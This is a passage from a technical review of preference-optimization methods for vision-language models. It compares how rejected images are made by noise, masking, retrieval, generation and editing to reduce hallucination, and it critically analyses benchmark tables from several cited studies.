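Even so, whole-image noise gained MFPO almost nothing on Object HalBench (21.7% against 21.9% without the term), whereas in CHiP it nearly halved the rate. The two studies differ in base model and loss, and possibly in noise schedule, so the cause is unclear. What helped MFPO was choosing where the noise goes. Jiang and colleagues do this in four steps:

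1. Build a graph of the words in the preferred answer, linking words that stand near each other or have similar meanings.
2. Rank the words with a version of PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by their links, and keep the top few as keywords.
3. Find each keyword's region in the image with a modified version of Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects.
4. Add diffusion noise inside those regions only, or across the whole image if no region turns up.

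Jiang and colleagues checked each half of this pipeline by hand on 100 examples. The keywords named important objects in 86% of cases, and the outlining step was right more than 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the noise lands on an important object in somewhat over three quarters of images. Using LISA, a segmentation model that can reason about a description, raised the outlining step's accuracy above 95%.

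A second comparison supports the same conclusion. When both methods trained on RLHF-V, mDPO with its random crops reached 29.3% on Object HalBench and MFPO reached 13.4%. MFPO's easy-to-hard schedule explains part of that gap, but MFPO still reached 16.0% without it. Since the two losses have the same three terms, the choice of rejected image probably accounts for much of the rest, along with any differences in training settings.

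A model can also lower these rates by describing less. The full CHiP method reduced object coverage on AMBER from 61.0% to 57.8%, while ordinary DPO left it unchanged. CHiP and MFPO do not report coverage in their comparisons of rejected images, so some operations may have scored better partly because they led to shorter or more cautious descriptions.

### How much noise, tested on alt-text

Alt-text is the short description that a screen reader speaks aloud in place of an image. In *MCM-DPO*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.6-7B to write alt-text for social media posts, using the post's text as an additional input. They first fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 user-written examples, then applied a preference loss with seven terms, four of which involve a rejected image. The scores below measure overlap with user-written alt-text for 1,702 Pinterest images, and higher is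 better.

| Rejected image | ROUGE-L | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 300 steps | 37.00 | 37.40 | 188.29 |
| Noise, 500 steps | 37.53 | 38.00 | 194.55 |
| Noise, 700 steps | 39.54 | 40.60 | 207.98 |
| Noise, 800 steps | 39.06 | 40.97 | 205.37 |
| Noise, 1,000 steps | 39.45 | 41.35 | 204.17 |
| Crop | 39.15 | 39.02 | 205.17 |
| Black | 39.41 | 40.41 | 200.39 |
| Random other image | 37.63 | 39.44 | 194.71 |
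| Rotation | 37.23 | 37.47 | 191.37 |

Fu and colleagues again conclude that similarity to the original generally helps, and they choose 700 steps. Their results support that choice better than the general claim, because altering the image too little lowered scores on this task much more than altering it too much. The lightest noise keeps the image closest to the original of all the noise levels, but it has the lowest score in every column, well below black images. At 1,000 steps, where the common schedule leaves essentially nothing of the photo, the model did almost as well as at 700 and had the highest METEOR score.

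The results are limited evidence about hallucination, since word overlap doesn't measure it directly. The random-image scores also need checking, because they match the scores from a different experiment, in which Fu and colleagues removed three of the loss terms, on all four metrics they report. One of the two rows may be a copying error.

### Picking the mask that removes the most

Feng and colleagues' method, PEA-DPO, looks for important content without using keywords or outlines. It makes 30 copies of the image and hides a different random 9% of each. It compares each copy with the original using CLIP, a model that maps images with similar content to similar vectors. The copy with the lowest cosine similarity to the original becomes the rejected image. All the masks are the same size, so a low similarity suggests that the mask hid something important.

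Drawing more random masks raises the chance that at least one hides the key object. If one mask in 20 would hide it, 30 draws include at least one such mask 79% of the time. But CLIP selects the mask by comparing whole images, without using the question or the answer. For a question about a small sign in the background, the image with the lowest similarity may be one that masks the person in front.

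Feng and colleagues compared the selected masks with four other operations on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 13,000 training images and the loss without a reference model. The first row comes from a separate test in which they left out the image-contrast term.

| Rejected image | MMHalBench grade | MMHalBench hallucination rate | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image-contrast term | 2.81 | 38% | 2.5 | – |
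| Selected 9% mask | 3.03 | 36% | 1.9 | 10.3% |
| Black | 2.90 | 41% | 2.4 | 12.3% |
| Crop | 2.69 | 42% | 2.1 | 11.3% |
| Random blocks, 30% hidden | 2.64 | 42% | 2.8 | 14.1% |
| Rotation | 2.47 | 46% | 2.6 | 12.5% |

The selected masks have the best result in every column. As with CHiP, several of the alternatives look no better than omitting image pairs, although differences of 0.2 in the MMHalBench grade are within its sampling error. The comparison does not include a single random 9% mask, which would isolate the effect of the selection step. The block masks hide more than three times as much of the image as the selected masks, so the two differ in both size and placement.

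Feng and colleagues attribute the ranking to how much key content each alteration removes. They think crops, rotations and random blocks leave too much of it in place, and blacking out the image removes everything. This seems to conflict with CHiP's conclusion that rejected images closer to the true one work better.

### When the altered image still fits the answer

A crop that still shows the brown dog on the sofa is a false negative, because the dataset marks it as the wrong image for an answer it still supports. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of the correct answer given the crop. The model can satisfy the loss only by responding to something irrelevant, such as the tighter framing.

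Ding and colleagues studied this problem in video, where they call such clips false-rejected. They trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on 10,000 ordinary question-answer examples, with altered clips as the rejected input and no rejected answers. Their alterations included cropping, shuffling or reversing the frames, changing the frame rate, and substituting a clip from the same long video or from another one. Drastic changes to the content helped little, and the loss fell quickly because the clips were easy to tell apart. Alterations that stayed close to the original reduced hallucination more, but training was less stable. The best alteration, substituting another clip from the same video, improved the hallucination score by 3.5% and lowered the general video score by 1.1%. Reversing the frames improved the hallucination score by only 1.0%.

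Whether an alteration works depends on the question. Reversing a clip changes the correct answer to "What happens first?" but usually not to "What color is the car?". To test this, Ding and colleagues used GPT-4o to select 3,000 questions about direction, speed or order, and drew another 3,000 at random. They trained one model on each set, with shuffled clips as the rejected input. The model trained on the time-related questions hallucinated less than the baseline and kept its general ability. The model trained on the random questions had an unstable loss, and its general performance fell.

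Both runs used the same alteration, so similarity to the original can't easily explain the difference. This is the most direct evidence here that the rejected input has to stop supporting the answer. But questions about time might be better training material for a video model regardless of what the rejected clips look like. Training on the same questions with cropped clips, for example, would have helped separate the two explanations.

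Filtering questions with GPT-4o is costly, so PaMi-VDPO lets the model weight several candidates during training. For each example it makes a set of altered clips $m_1,\dots,m_N$, chosen to stay close to the original, and uses the loss

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(m_w,q,y_w)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,\hat r_\theta(m_i,q,y_w)\Big).$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's output distributions for the original clip and for candidate $i$. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, so a reversed clip should get a low weight when the question is about color and a higher one when it is about order. With 10,000 examples, the method improved the hallucination score by 5.3% and kept general performance stable.

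This formula is not specific to video and could also be used with several crops or masks of a photo. Its weakness is that the weights depend on the outputs of the model being trained. If the model ignores a visual detail, removing it barely changes the output, so a candidate that removes exactly that detail gets a low weight. The weighting protects against false negatives but also reduces the influence of examples that expose a blind spot. Generating more candidates makes it more likely, but not certain, that at least one removes the evidence.

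### Reconciling closeness with removal

CHiP and PEA-DPO seem to conflict largely because they use "similar" differently. A photo with 9% hidden is still much closer to the original than a black image or a small crop. PEA-DPO chooses the least similar of 30 images that are all close to the original, so the image it chooses still meets the requirement for closeness. Ding and colleagues also first restrict the candidates to close ones, then favor the one that changes the output most. MFPO likewise adds noise to key regions and leaves the rest of the image intact.

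The rejected image should resemble the original, but the answer should no longer fit it. Considering these two requirements separately explains most of the rankings. Rotation and light noise keep the scene recognizable, but the answer usually still fits. A random photo rarely fits the answer, but it also differs from the original in many other ways. Targeted damage meets both requirements better than the alternatives, and it performed best in both studies that tried it.

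Black images don't fit as neatly. They were among the worst choices in CHiP, second on MMHalBench grade in PEA-DPO, and close to the top for alt-text. One reason they can work follows from the earlier split of the margin into a text part and an image part. If the model treats a black image as no image at all, then $\log\pi(y_w\mid m_l,q)\approx\log\pi(y_w\mid q)$, and the quantity inside the image-contrast loss becomes

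$$u\approx\beta\big[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big].$$

Training with a black image as the rejected image rewards the model for increasing how much the photo adds to the answer's probability. It therefore discourages answers that are probable from the question alone, much like Chen and Li's penalty on text-only gains. This could help a model that generally neglects the image, but it doesn't teach the model which part of the image matters.

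A targeted mask can give a more specific training signal than a black image, especially when the answer is a long description. Suppose the description names ten objects and the mask hides one. For words about the nine visible objects, the gradients under the two images are nearly the same and largely cancel, so most of the remaining gradient comes from words whose probability depends on the hidden object. A black image removes the visual evidence for all ten objects.

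The loss function may also affect how well black images work as rejected images. In CHiP, a pair's weight shrinks as the model learns to separate the two images, which should happen quickly when one of them is black. PEA-DPO's loss keeps a pair at full weight until the log-probability gap reaches 4.5 per token, when each token is on average about 90 times more probable under the true image, so black images may contribute for longer. Nobody has compared the two losses on the same set of rejected images.

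A proper test of the two demands would keep the altered image equally similar to the original and vary only whether the answer still fits it. For example, half of the pairs could hide an object that the answer mentions, and the other half could hide an irrelevant area of the same size. MFPO's comparison of key regions with a random 20% of the image comes close, but the key regions don't necessarily cover 20%.

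### Choosing an operation

The evidence supports the following procedure, though the later steps rest more on reasoning than on experiments.

1. List what the image must show for the preferred answer to be right. If that is an object, an attribute or a count, find the region with a segmentation model and cover it or add noise there, leaving the rest of the image alone.
2. If the answer depends on the whole scene, or the segmentation model finds nothing, use a crop that keeps less than 20% of the area or add noise everywhere. Try several values of $T$ and record the noise schedule with them. Include heavy noise in the trial, since for alt-text it did much better than light noise.
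3. Match the alteration to the question. Rotation is a poor choice for asking what an object is, and removing color is useful only when the answer mentions color.
4. Look at about 100 pairs and count how often the answer still fits the altered image. If this happens often, make several candidates per image and have a different model from the one in training check them.
5. Compute $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,q)$ for each pair. A value near zero can mean that the evidence is still visible, in which case the pair should go. It can also mean that the model overlooks missing evidence, and such a pair is worth keeping. Only a look at the images can tell which. If nearly all the values are large, the altered images are probably too easy to recognize.
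6. Train two controls on the same response pairs, one without the image-contrast term and one with black images. A more elaborate operation is worth its cost only if it beats both by more than the test's sampling error, without a loss of coverage.

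## Making the rejected image by retrieval, generation or editing

A model can learn to detect the damage, as in the earlier example of grey speckle, so several groups use rejected images that look like ordinary photos. They search a collection for a similar photo, generate a new one from a caption, or edit one detail of the original.

### The style shortcut

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, argue that a model trained against damaged images can learn to reject whatever looks unrealistic, without connecting its answer to details in the image. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every answer by 20 under noisy images and changes nothing under clean ones. With $\beta=0.1$, the image-contrast loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127, although the model has learned nothing about what the images show and its answers about clean images are the same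 as before.

An undamaged image can also have a recognizable style. Wu and colleagues note that most of their contrasting images come from inpainting, which fills in an erased region, or from other kinds of editing. They therefore use a two-sided objective, which doesn't reward the model for always rejecting the edited image.

The best evidence that irrelevant differences do harm comes from charts. A chart is drawn by plotting code, so a small edit to the code can lower one bar without changing the rest of the picture. In *Learning More from Less*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 edit the code for 10,000 charts, each paired with a question, so that the correct answer changed. In a second version of the data, the edits also changed things that don't affect the answer, such as colors and unrelated data points. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each version with a response loss and an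 image-contrast term, then tested it on CharXiv, a set of questions about real-world charts, where it had scored 61.4 before training.

| Training pairs | Only answer-relevant changes | Irrelevant changes added |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| The half with the least similar charts | 69.3 | 56.3 |
| The half with the most similar charts | 61.8 | 61.4 |

The 56.3 may be an error, because weighting its two component scores as in the other rows gives 59.5. Either figure is below the untrained model's score. Pairs with larger visible differences were the best training data when only the answer-relevant part changed, but the worst when irrelevant changes were mixed in. The response loss uses only the original chart, so the harm most likely came through the image-contrast term.

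The bottom row shows the opposite problem, where the model learned almost nothing from pairs that looked nearly identical, even without irrelevant changes. Bao and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen, so the model could not learn a difference that the encoder did not capture.

The evidence is weaker for photos. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* introduced a method called SymMPO and compared five kinds of contrasting image when training models with SymMPO and with mDPO. Training with retrieved photos, generated photos or heavily noised originals gave better results on three hallucination tests than training with black images or crops. If learning to reject damaged images were a serious problem, the noised originals should have done worse than the retrieved and generated photos. However, retrieved and generated photos also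 differ from the original in layout and lighting, which gives the model other shortcuts. Unlike the chart experiment, this one therefore doesn't separate the effect of a shortcut from the effect of a lost detail.

### Retrieving a similar photo

SymMPO's main version takes its contrasting images from the training set itself. It computes a CLIP vector for every image in a set of 21,400 image-question pairs and matches each image with its nearest neighbor. SymMPO needs a correct answer for both images, so one model captions the retrieved image and another rewrites sampled answers to agree with the caption.

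Two published examples show how little control retrieval gives. In one, the question is how the people in the photo know each other. The original shows two men and a woman at a dining table, and the retrieved photo shows two men, a woman and a child at another table. The original answer's main claim, that they are a family sharing a meal, could be true of both photos. Only details such as the colors of the chairs make the answer wrong for the second. In the other example, a green forest with layered rocks is matched with an autumn forest containing a fallen log. Most of the original description is wrong for the retrieved photo, but the model could tell the two apart by the season alone.

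Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Align*, add a check on the text. They start from 11,000 images and process each one as follows:

1. A strong model writes the preferred answer.
2. GPT-4o mini blanks out the words in it that refer to objects, attributes or relations.
3. A CLIP search ranks the other training images by similarity to the original.
4. A model fills in the blanks while looking at the most similar image.
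5. A text encoder compares the completed answer with the preferred one. If their cosine similarity is below 0.95, the completed answer becomes the rejected answer and the retrieved photo becomes the rejected image. Otherwise, the search moves on to the next photo.

The inequality in step 5 of the published pseudocode is reversed, but the description in the text is correct. The step also offers some protection against false negatives, because if a model given the retrieved photo fills the blanks with different words, the original words probably don't describe that photo. However, the model may have filled a blank incorrectly, and one changed word can be enough to pass.

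On the same response pairs, adding the image-contrast term to DPO raised the POPE scores of LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B by 0.6 to 1.6 points. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the changes ranged from −0.1 to +0.5 points. Xing and colleagues present retrieval as an improvement on mDPO's random crops, but they support this only with argument. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) later evaluated both methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *HII-DPO*. Absent objects appeared in 36.2% of Re-Align's Object HalBench descriptions and 30.7% of mDPO's, while their AMBER hallucination rates were about equal (26.8% and 27.5%). The two models had different training data, so these results don't show that crops are better, but they don't support the claim that retrieval is better either.

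### Generating a new photo from a caption

For the generated photos, SymMPO's developers used LLaVA-1.5-7B to caption each original and gave the caption to FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, which introduced the IC-VCO method, argues that a caption can't list everything in a photo, so the generator fills in the rest and the background, lighting and style all change at once.

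Generating the rejected image from a caption of the original also tends to preserve the wrong things. Given the caption "a brown dog on a sofa", the generator produces a different brown dog on a different sofa. The preferred answer still fits the new image, so the pair is a false negative, even though everything the answer doesn't mention has changed. Some methods avoid this by generating from a caption that contains an error, such as "a black dog on a sofa". The original answer is then wrong for the new image, but the rest of the scene still changes.

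### Filtering pairs that already exist

Wu and colleagues built their dataset, MVC, from two existing collections of paired images, CounterCurate and FineCops-Ref. In each pair, the second image changes an object, an attribute, a count or a position. Many of these images are synthetic, and some fail to contradict the original caption, so Wu and colleagues kept a pair only if it passed two tests:

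- The cosine similarity of the two images is above 0.7 according to SigLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, as CLIP is. This removes pairs that show quite different scenes.
- Their similarity is below 0.5 according to DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. This removes pairs whose visible difference is too small.

The filter and sampling reduced about 128,000 pairs to 11,149. Of these, 7,189 change an object or attribute, 3,041 a position and 919 a count. Left-right changes skip the filter because they are made by mirroring photos, without an image generator. Next, GPT-4o wrote a question for each pair of captions and rephrased the captions as answers, keeping the contrast explicit. For example, one pair differs only in whether a woman sweeping the floor has blonde or black hair, and GPT-4o asked about her hair color and clothes.

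To test this preparation, Wu and colleagues used their two-sided method, S-VCO, to train LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B on MVC and, separately, on an equally large random sample of the raw pairs. The average improvement over the starting model was 8.59% with MVC and 6.83% with the raw pairs. The raw pairs had neither filtered images nor rewritten text, so the difference can't be attributed to the filter alone. Nearly all of the difference comes from MM-Vet and the MMHalBench grade, which both rely on GPT-4 to grade written answers, so the better text may have mattered as much as the better images. They also chose each model's best checkpoint by its average on the tests used for this comparison, which makes the 1.8-point gap harder to trust.

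Even with better images, mDPO's one-sided objective did not outperform ordinary DPO in this study. On MVC, ordinary DPO improved LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B by 4.70% and mDPO improved it by 4.67%. DPO improved LLaVA-1.5-7B by 7.54% and mDPO improved it by 1.43%, although the mDPO run for that model used a tenth of the learning rate to keep training stable.

### Editing one detail

IC-VCO makes new pairs by changing one detail of the original photo. It starts from SymMPO's data, where each example already has a preferred and a rejected answer. Suppose the preferred answer is "a brown dog on a sofa" and the rejected one is "a black dog on a sofa, next to a cat". The pipeline would handle this example in four steps.

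1. **Plan.** QwenVL-Plus, a vision-language model, looks for an error in the rejected answer that an edit could make true. It might write the instruction "change the dog's fur from brown to black" and label it an attribute edit.
2. **Rewrite.** The same model changes only the necessary words of the preferred answer, giving "a black dog on a sofa". It doesn't reuse the old rejected answer, which also mentions a cat that the edited photo won't contain. The pipeline records which tokens changed.
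3. **Edit.** The image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, works on squares of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The pipeline enlarges a 640 by 480 photo to 1024 by 768, fills the remaining space with white, and applies the instruction. It then cuts off the white margins and restores the original size, so that the unedited parts of the two photos line up.
4. **Verify.** QwenVL-Plus checks that the dog is now black and that nothing else has changed much. It corrects small mistakes in the new answer, and the pipeline discards failed edits.

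In the resulting pair, "dog" and "sofa" are true of both photos, and only "brown" is false of the edited one. If the rejected answer contains no suitable error, the planner picks a detail from the preferred answer and writes an edit that contradicts it.

The pipeline produced 19,453 pairs, a success rate of 91%. In 15,738 of them the edit makes an existing error true, and in 3,715 it contradicts the preferred answer. The edited photos have an average CLIP similarity to the original of 94.72, compared with 72.88 for generated ones. High similarity alone doesn't make a good rejected image, since an edit that changed nothing would score 100. Many of these pairs would probably fail MVC's requirement of a DINOv2 similarity below 0.5, because most of the photo stays the same.

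### What changed with edited photos

The IC-VCO paper reports scores for six methods trained on generated and on edited data, averaged over five tests of hallucination and visual perception. IC-VCO puts both images in one prompt, and V-DPO also uses image pairs.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, generated | Edited | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, generated | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
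| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

Every method improved with the edited data, and the five existing ones gained 0.08 to 1.23 points. The consistency is encouraging, but it isn't enough to conclude that edited photos make better rejected images. DPO has no image-contrast term, yet it gained an average of 0.60 points across the two models, compared with 0.46 for mDPO. The edited data also came with closely matched answers, and all six methods used the recorded token changes to concentrate part of the loss on the words that differ. Either the matched answers or the token weighting could help DPO without any comparison between images. A cleaner test would keep the answers and token weights fixed and change only the photos.

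In the training logs, reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred side has the higher implicit reward, was lower on edited data than on generated data. The IC-VCO paper interprets this as a sign that the model can no longer rely on coarse differences. Failed edits that the verifier missed would also lower the accuracy, because better visual skill doesn't help with a wrong label. A manual check of the pairs that the model keeps getting wrong would show which explanation matters more.

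The gains were also uneven. For mDPO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, the AMBER score for object existence rose from 88.4 to 92.6, but the score for relations between objects fell from 77.2 to 74.6. Relation scores fell for all six methods on that model, though S-VCO's fell by less than 0.1. Results on LLaVA-OneVision were mixed. One likely reason is that only 828 of the 19,453 edits, about 4%, change a relation.

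### Images that induce a hallucination

An edit is most useful when it removes something that the model would mention anyway. A kitchen with the sink covered is a good example, because the rest of the room still suggests a sink. Yang, Guo and colleagues search for such cases with their method, HII-DPO, named after "hallucination-inducing images":

1. GroundingDINO, an object detector, finds objects from 80 common categories in a photo.
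2. The pipeline masks one kind of object and runs the detector again, repeating this until the detector no longer finds it.
3. The model that they want to train describes the masked photo ten times.
4. The pipeline keeps the photo if at least five descriptions mention the missing object.

This procedure also helps explain why an answer is sometimes about as probable under the altered image as under the original. The detector checks that the object is gone, and the descriptions show whether the model recognizes that it is missing.

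HII-DPO's main loss compares a preferred and a rejected answer, both scored under the masked photo. The two answers share their opening and differ in one sentence, where the rejected one mentions an absent object. The table shows how results changed when Yang and colleagues varied parts of the method for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MOH is their own test of about 800 masked photos that several models got wrong.

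| Version | Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object | AMBER hallucination rate | MOH, descriptions with the masked object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.7% | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Full method | 4.0% | 13.5% | 18.8% |
| Objects masked at random | 9.3% | 15.8% | 37.2% |
| One masking pass | 9.2% | 15.6% | – |
| Detector threshold 0.25 instead of 0.35 | 7.2% | 14.6% | – |
| Detector threshold 0.45 instead of 0.35 | 9.3% | 15.4% | – |
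| Pairs of whole answers | 12.5% | 16.9% | – |

Most of the improvement remains when the pipeline masks objects at random. Choosing photos that fool the model helps further, especially on MOH, but MOH's photos were selected the same way from a different image collection. On Object HalBench, a small change in the detector's threshold mattered as much as dropping the selection step, so some of these differences may come from variation between training runs. Using whole answers instead of single sentences hurt results more than any change to the images did.

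Yang and colleagues also tested their images in an image-contrast term, which is closer to the use this report covers. They took response pairs from an earlier method, SENTINEL, and added the masked photos as rejected images and the unmasked ones as preferred images. The hallucination rate fell from 5.5% to 1.5% on Object HalBench and from 14.6% to 6.7% on AMBER. Scores for general ability fell slightly, from 78.4 to 77.0 on VQAv2 and from 69.2 to 67.9 on ScienceQA.

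They attribute the decline to the loss penalizing the whole answer under the masked photo, including the parts that are still true. The model then becomes more cautious and describes less, which could also account for some of the drop in hallucination. They report no object-coverage score, which would settle this, and no version with randomly chosen masks in the image-contrast term. Masking also visibly damages the image, which retrieval and editing were meant to avoid. Still, a model that had only learned to recognize masks should not have improved on Object HalBench, which uses ordinary photos.

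### Costs, missing edits and leftover traces

IC-VCO's editor took 14 seconds per photo on one Nvidia H20 GPU and used up to 59 GB of memory. At that speed, 19,453 edits take about 76 GPU-hours, plus the calls to QwenVL-Plus for planning, rewriting and verification. Editing charts takes less compute because code makes the changes. In a small trial with 2,000 chart pairs, Bao and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and the CharXiv score fell only from 67.6 to 66.2.

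Dependence on outside models also affects which pairs are kept. QwenVL-Plus both plans and verifies IC-VCO's edits, so it may approve mistakes it can't detect. The 91% success rate is the share that passed this automatic process. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports acceptance rates for 936 generated images that were meant to contradict a model's expectations. The rates were 90.2% for shape and 88.9% for color, but only 38.5% for spatial relations and 36.4% for counting. Some of the images that failed were ambiguous or of poor quality, so the rates don't measure editing skill alone. But a pipeline that only discards its failures will end up with many color changes and few changes in number or position. Setting a quota for each type of edit would prevent this, though the difficult types would need more attempts. Mirroring the photo is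 an easy way to swap left and right, provided that the photo contains no readable text.

Editing can also leave traces outside the edited region. In IC-VCO's pipeline, the whole rejected photo goes through resizing and an image generator, while the original goes through neither. Slight changes in texture could then reveal which photo was rejected, and the model could again use the style shortcut, this time through differences that people can't easily see. The study of training priors addresses this in its own image set by also passing the original photos through the image model, with instructions to reproduce the scene and keep the answer unchanged, so that both sides carry the same traces. For a training set, this would roughly double the amount of editing, and the reproduced photos would need checking too.

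Before doing that, one can train a small classifier to tell original photos from edited ones using only the image, without the question or answer. If it works on new photos, the vision-language model could also learn to tell them apart this way.

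## Variants that always prefer the original image

Many later methods keep mDPO's one-sided objective and change the terms around it, their weights, or the shape of the loss. CHiP, MFPO and PEA-DPO do this, as does OPA-DPO, in which Yang and colleagues mask 30% of the pixels. *V-DPO* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds visual evidence into the reward itself. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Image-DPO, which trains on image pairs alone.

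### Six losses in one notation

Let $G_\theta$ be the gap between the two images in the trained model,

$$G_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,q),$$

and $G_{\text{ref}}$ the same gap in the reference model. mDPO's image-contrast loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta(G_\theta-G_{\text{ref}}))$. The table shows what each method does with an image pair.

| Method | Loss on an image pair | Reference model | Weight of the image loss | Anchor or margin | Rejected image | Training data |
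|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHiP | as in mDPO | starting model | 1 | none | noise, 500 steps | RLHF-V, 5,000 pairs |
| MFPO | as in mDPO | starting model | 1 | anchor at 0 | noise on key regions | RLHF-V |
| Image-DPO | as in mDPO | earlier version of the model | only term | none | blur, pixelation or edit | self-generated questions |
| OPA-DPO | as in mDPO, with token weights | model after fine-tuning | 0.2 | anchor at 0 | 30% of pixels masked | 4,800 samples from RLAIF-V |
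| V-DPO | $-\log\sigma((\beta-\alpha)G_\theta-\beta G_{\text{ref}})$ | starting model | same as response pairs | none | other half of an edited pair | 5,000 synthetic pairs |
| PEA-DPO | $\max(0,\gamma_m-G_\theta/\lvert y_w\rvert)$ | none | 0.2 | target of 4.5 per token | strongest of 30 small masks | 13,000 images from RLAIF-V |

The printed formula for Image-DPO in Luo and colleagues' paper uses probability ratios where DPO uses their logarithms. This is probably a misprint, because their derivation follows DPO's, but it is worth checking the released code before reimplementing the method. V-DPO fits the description "one-sided" only loosely. In its published example, the original photo shows a couple cutting a cake and the edited one shows them cutting a pile of rocks. The fixed answer is "a pile of rocks", so the edited picture is the preferred one. If a model learned to judge such pairs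 by their style, it would favor pictures that look edited.

### What the image term adds to the text terms

CHiP puts the image-contrast term next to three losses on response pairs. The first is ordinary DPO. The second gives extra weight to the words that differ between the two answers. For an answer $y$ with changed words $y_c$, it replaces the total log-probability with a weighted average,

$$s_\theta(y)=\frac{1}{|y|+w|y_c|}\Big(\sum_{t\in y}\log\pi_\theta(y_t)+w\sum_{t\in y_c}\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\Big),$$

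where each probability still depends on the image, the question and the earlier tokens. With "a brown dog on a sofa" against "a black dog on a sofa", only the color gets the extra weight $w$. Because this score is an average, it changes slowly, and the segment loss can keep training on a pair after the whole-response loss has nearly stopped.

The third loss works on single tokens and has a weight of only 0.1. For each answer, it adds up how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from the reference model's, then subtracts the rejected answer's total from the preferred answer's. Fu and colleagues block the gradient through the preferred answer's total. Minimizing the formula as printed therefore only moves the model's predictions along the rejected answer away from the reference model's.

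Their ablation on LLaVA-1.6-7B includes a version with just the response and image terms, which they call CMDPO.

| Terms in the loss | Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object | MMHalBench grade | MMHalBench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response (DPO) | 11.0% | 2.73 | 43.8% |
| Response and image (CMDPO) | 9.8% | 2.78 | 41.7% |
| Response, segment and token | 9.2% | 2.70 | 42.4% |
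| Response, image and token | 8.6% | 2.69 | 40.6% |
| Response, image and segment | 6.1% | 2.71 | 40.8% |
| All four (CHiP) | 4.9% | 2.89 | 39.6% |

Adding the image term to plain DPO lowers the hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 1.3 points, or about four descriptions out of 300, which is well within sampling error. Adding it to all three text losses lowers the rate by 4.3 points, or about thirteen descriptions, which is roughly two standard errors. CHiP's results therefore support the combination much better than they support the image term by itself. One possible reason is the value of $\beta$, which Fu and colleagues set to 0.5. At that value, widening the gap by 4 brings $\beta(G_\theta-G_{\text{ref}})$ to 2, which cuts the loss's weight to a quarter of its initial value. At the more common 0.1, the gap has to widen by 20 to have the same effect.

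Experts compared CHiP's and DPO's answers to 96 MMHalBench questions. They rated the answers equal on 61 questions (63.5%), preferred CHiP's on 23 (24%) and preferred DPO's on 12. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in ten. Fu and colleagues also tried training the image encoder, which most of these methods leave frozen. By their account, this helped DPO slightly but lowered CHiP's MMHalBench grade from 2.89 to 2.68, although the caption of their results table labels the trained and frozen encoders the other way round.

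Jiang and colleagues removed MFPO's response, image and anchor terms one at a time, then multiplied each by five. The anchor term, which they call a margin loss, is the same as mDPO's. The first column gives the weights of the three terms in that order. Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a grade of 2.07 and an Object HalBench rate of 53.6%.

| Response : image : anchor | MMHalBench grade | Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object |
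|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 : 1 | 2.46 | 21.9% |
| 0 : 1 : 1 | 2.34 | 24.4% |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 2.61 | 16.9% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 2.69 | 13.4% |
| 5 : 1 : 1 | 2.59 | 15.6% |
| 1 : 5 : 1 | 2.66 | 13.9% |
| 1 : 1 : 5 | 2.62 | 14.5% |

Surprisingly, the model in the second row hallucinated less than half as much after training, even though it was trained without rejected answers. Some of that reduction must come from the anchor, which trains the model on RLHF-V's corrected answers. A run with only the anchor would show how much.

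PEA-DPO's ablation gives a similar result. Feng and colleagues report an MMHalBench grade of 2.11 before training, 3.02 with both terms, 2.81 without the image term and 2.44 without the response term. This assumes that a minus sign in their row labels means the term was removed. Their text can also be read to mean that each label names the term they kept, which would make the image term the stronger of the two. The first reading is more natural and also fits the image term's low weight of 0.2.

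### How much weight to give the image term

Jiang and colleagues' table supports the conclusion that the exact weights hardly matter, since the best and worst of the last four rows differ by seven descriptions out of 300. This is weaker but more useful than their own conclusion that equal weights work best. Moving the anchor from 0 to 0.2 or 0.4 made results worse, again by only a few descriptions.

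They aim to balance the modalities, so that during training the reward margin on image pairs grows about as large as the one on response pairs. In their experiments, better rejected images brought the two margins closer together, and hallucination fell at the same time. But the size of the image margin is a poor target in itself, because a black rejected image could produce a large margin within a few steps and the model would learn little from it.

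OPA-DPO and PEA-DPO use a weight of 0.2, while MFPO uses equal weights. These choices don't conflict, because a weight tuned for one method is weak evidence of what suits another. OPA-DPO sums its image loss over two preferred answers per example, and PEA-DPO's loss has a different shape and scale.

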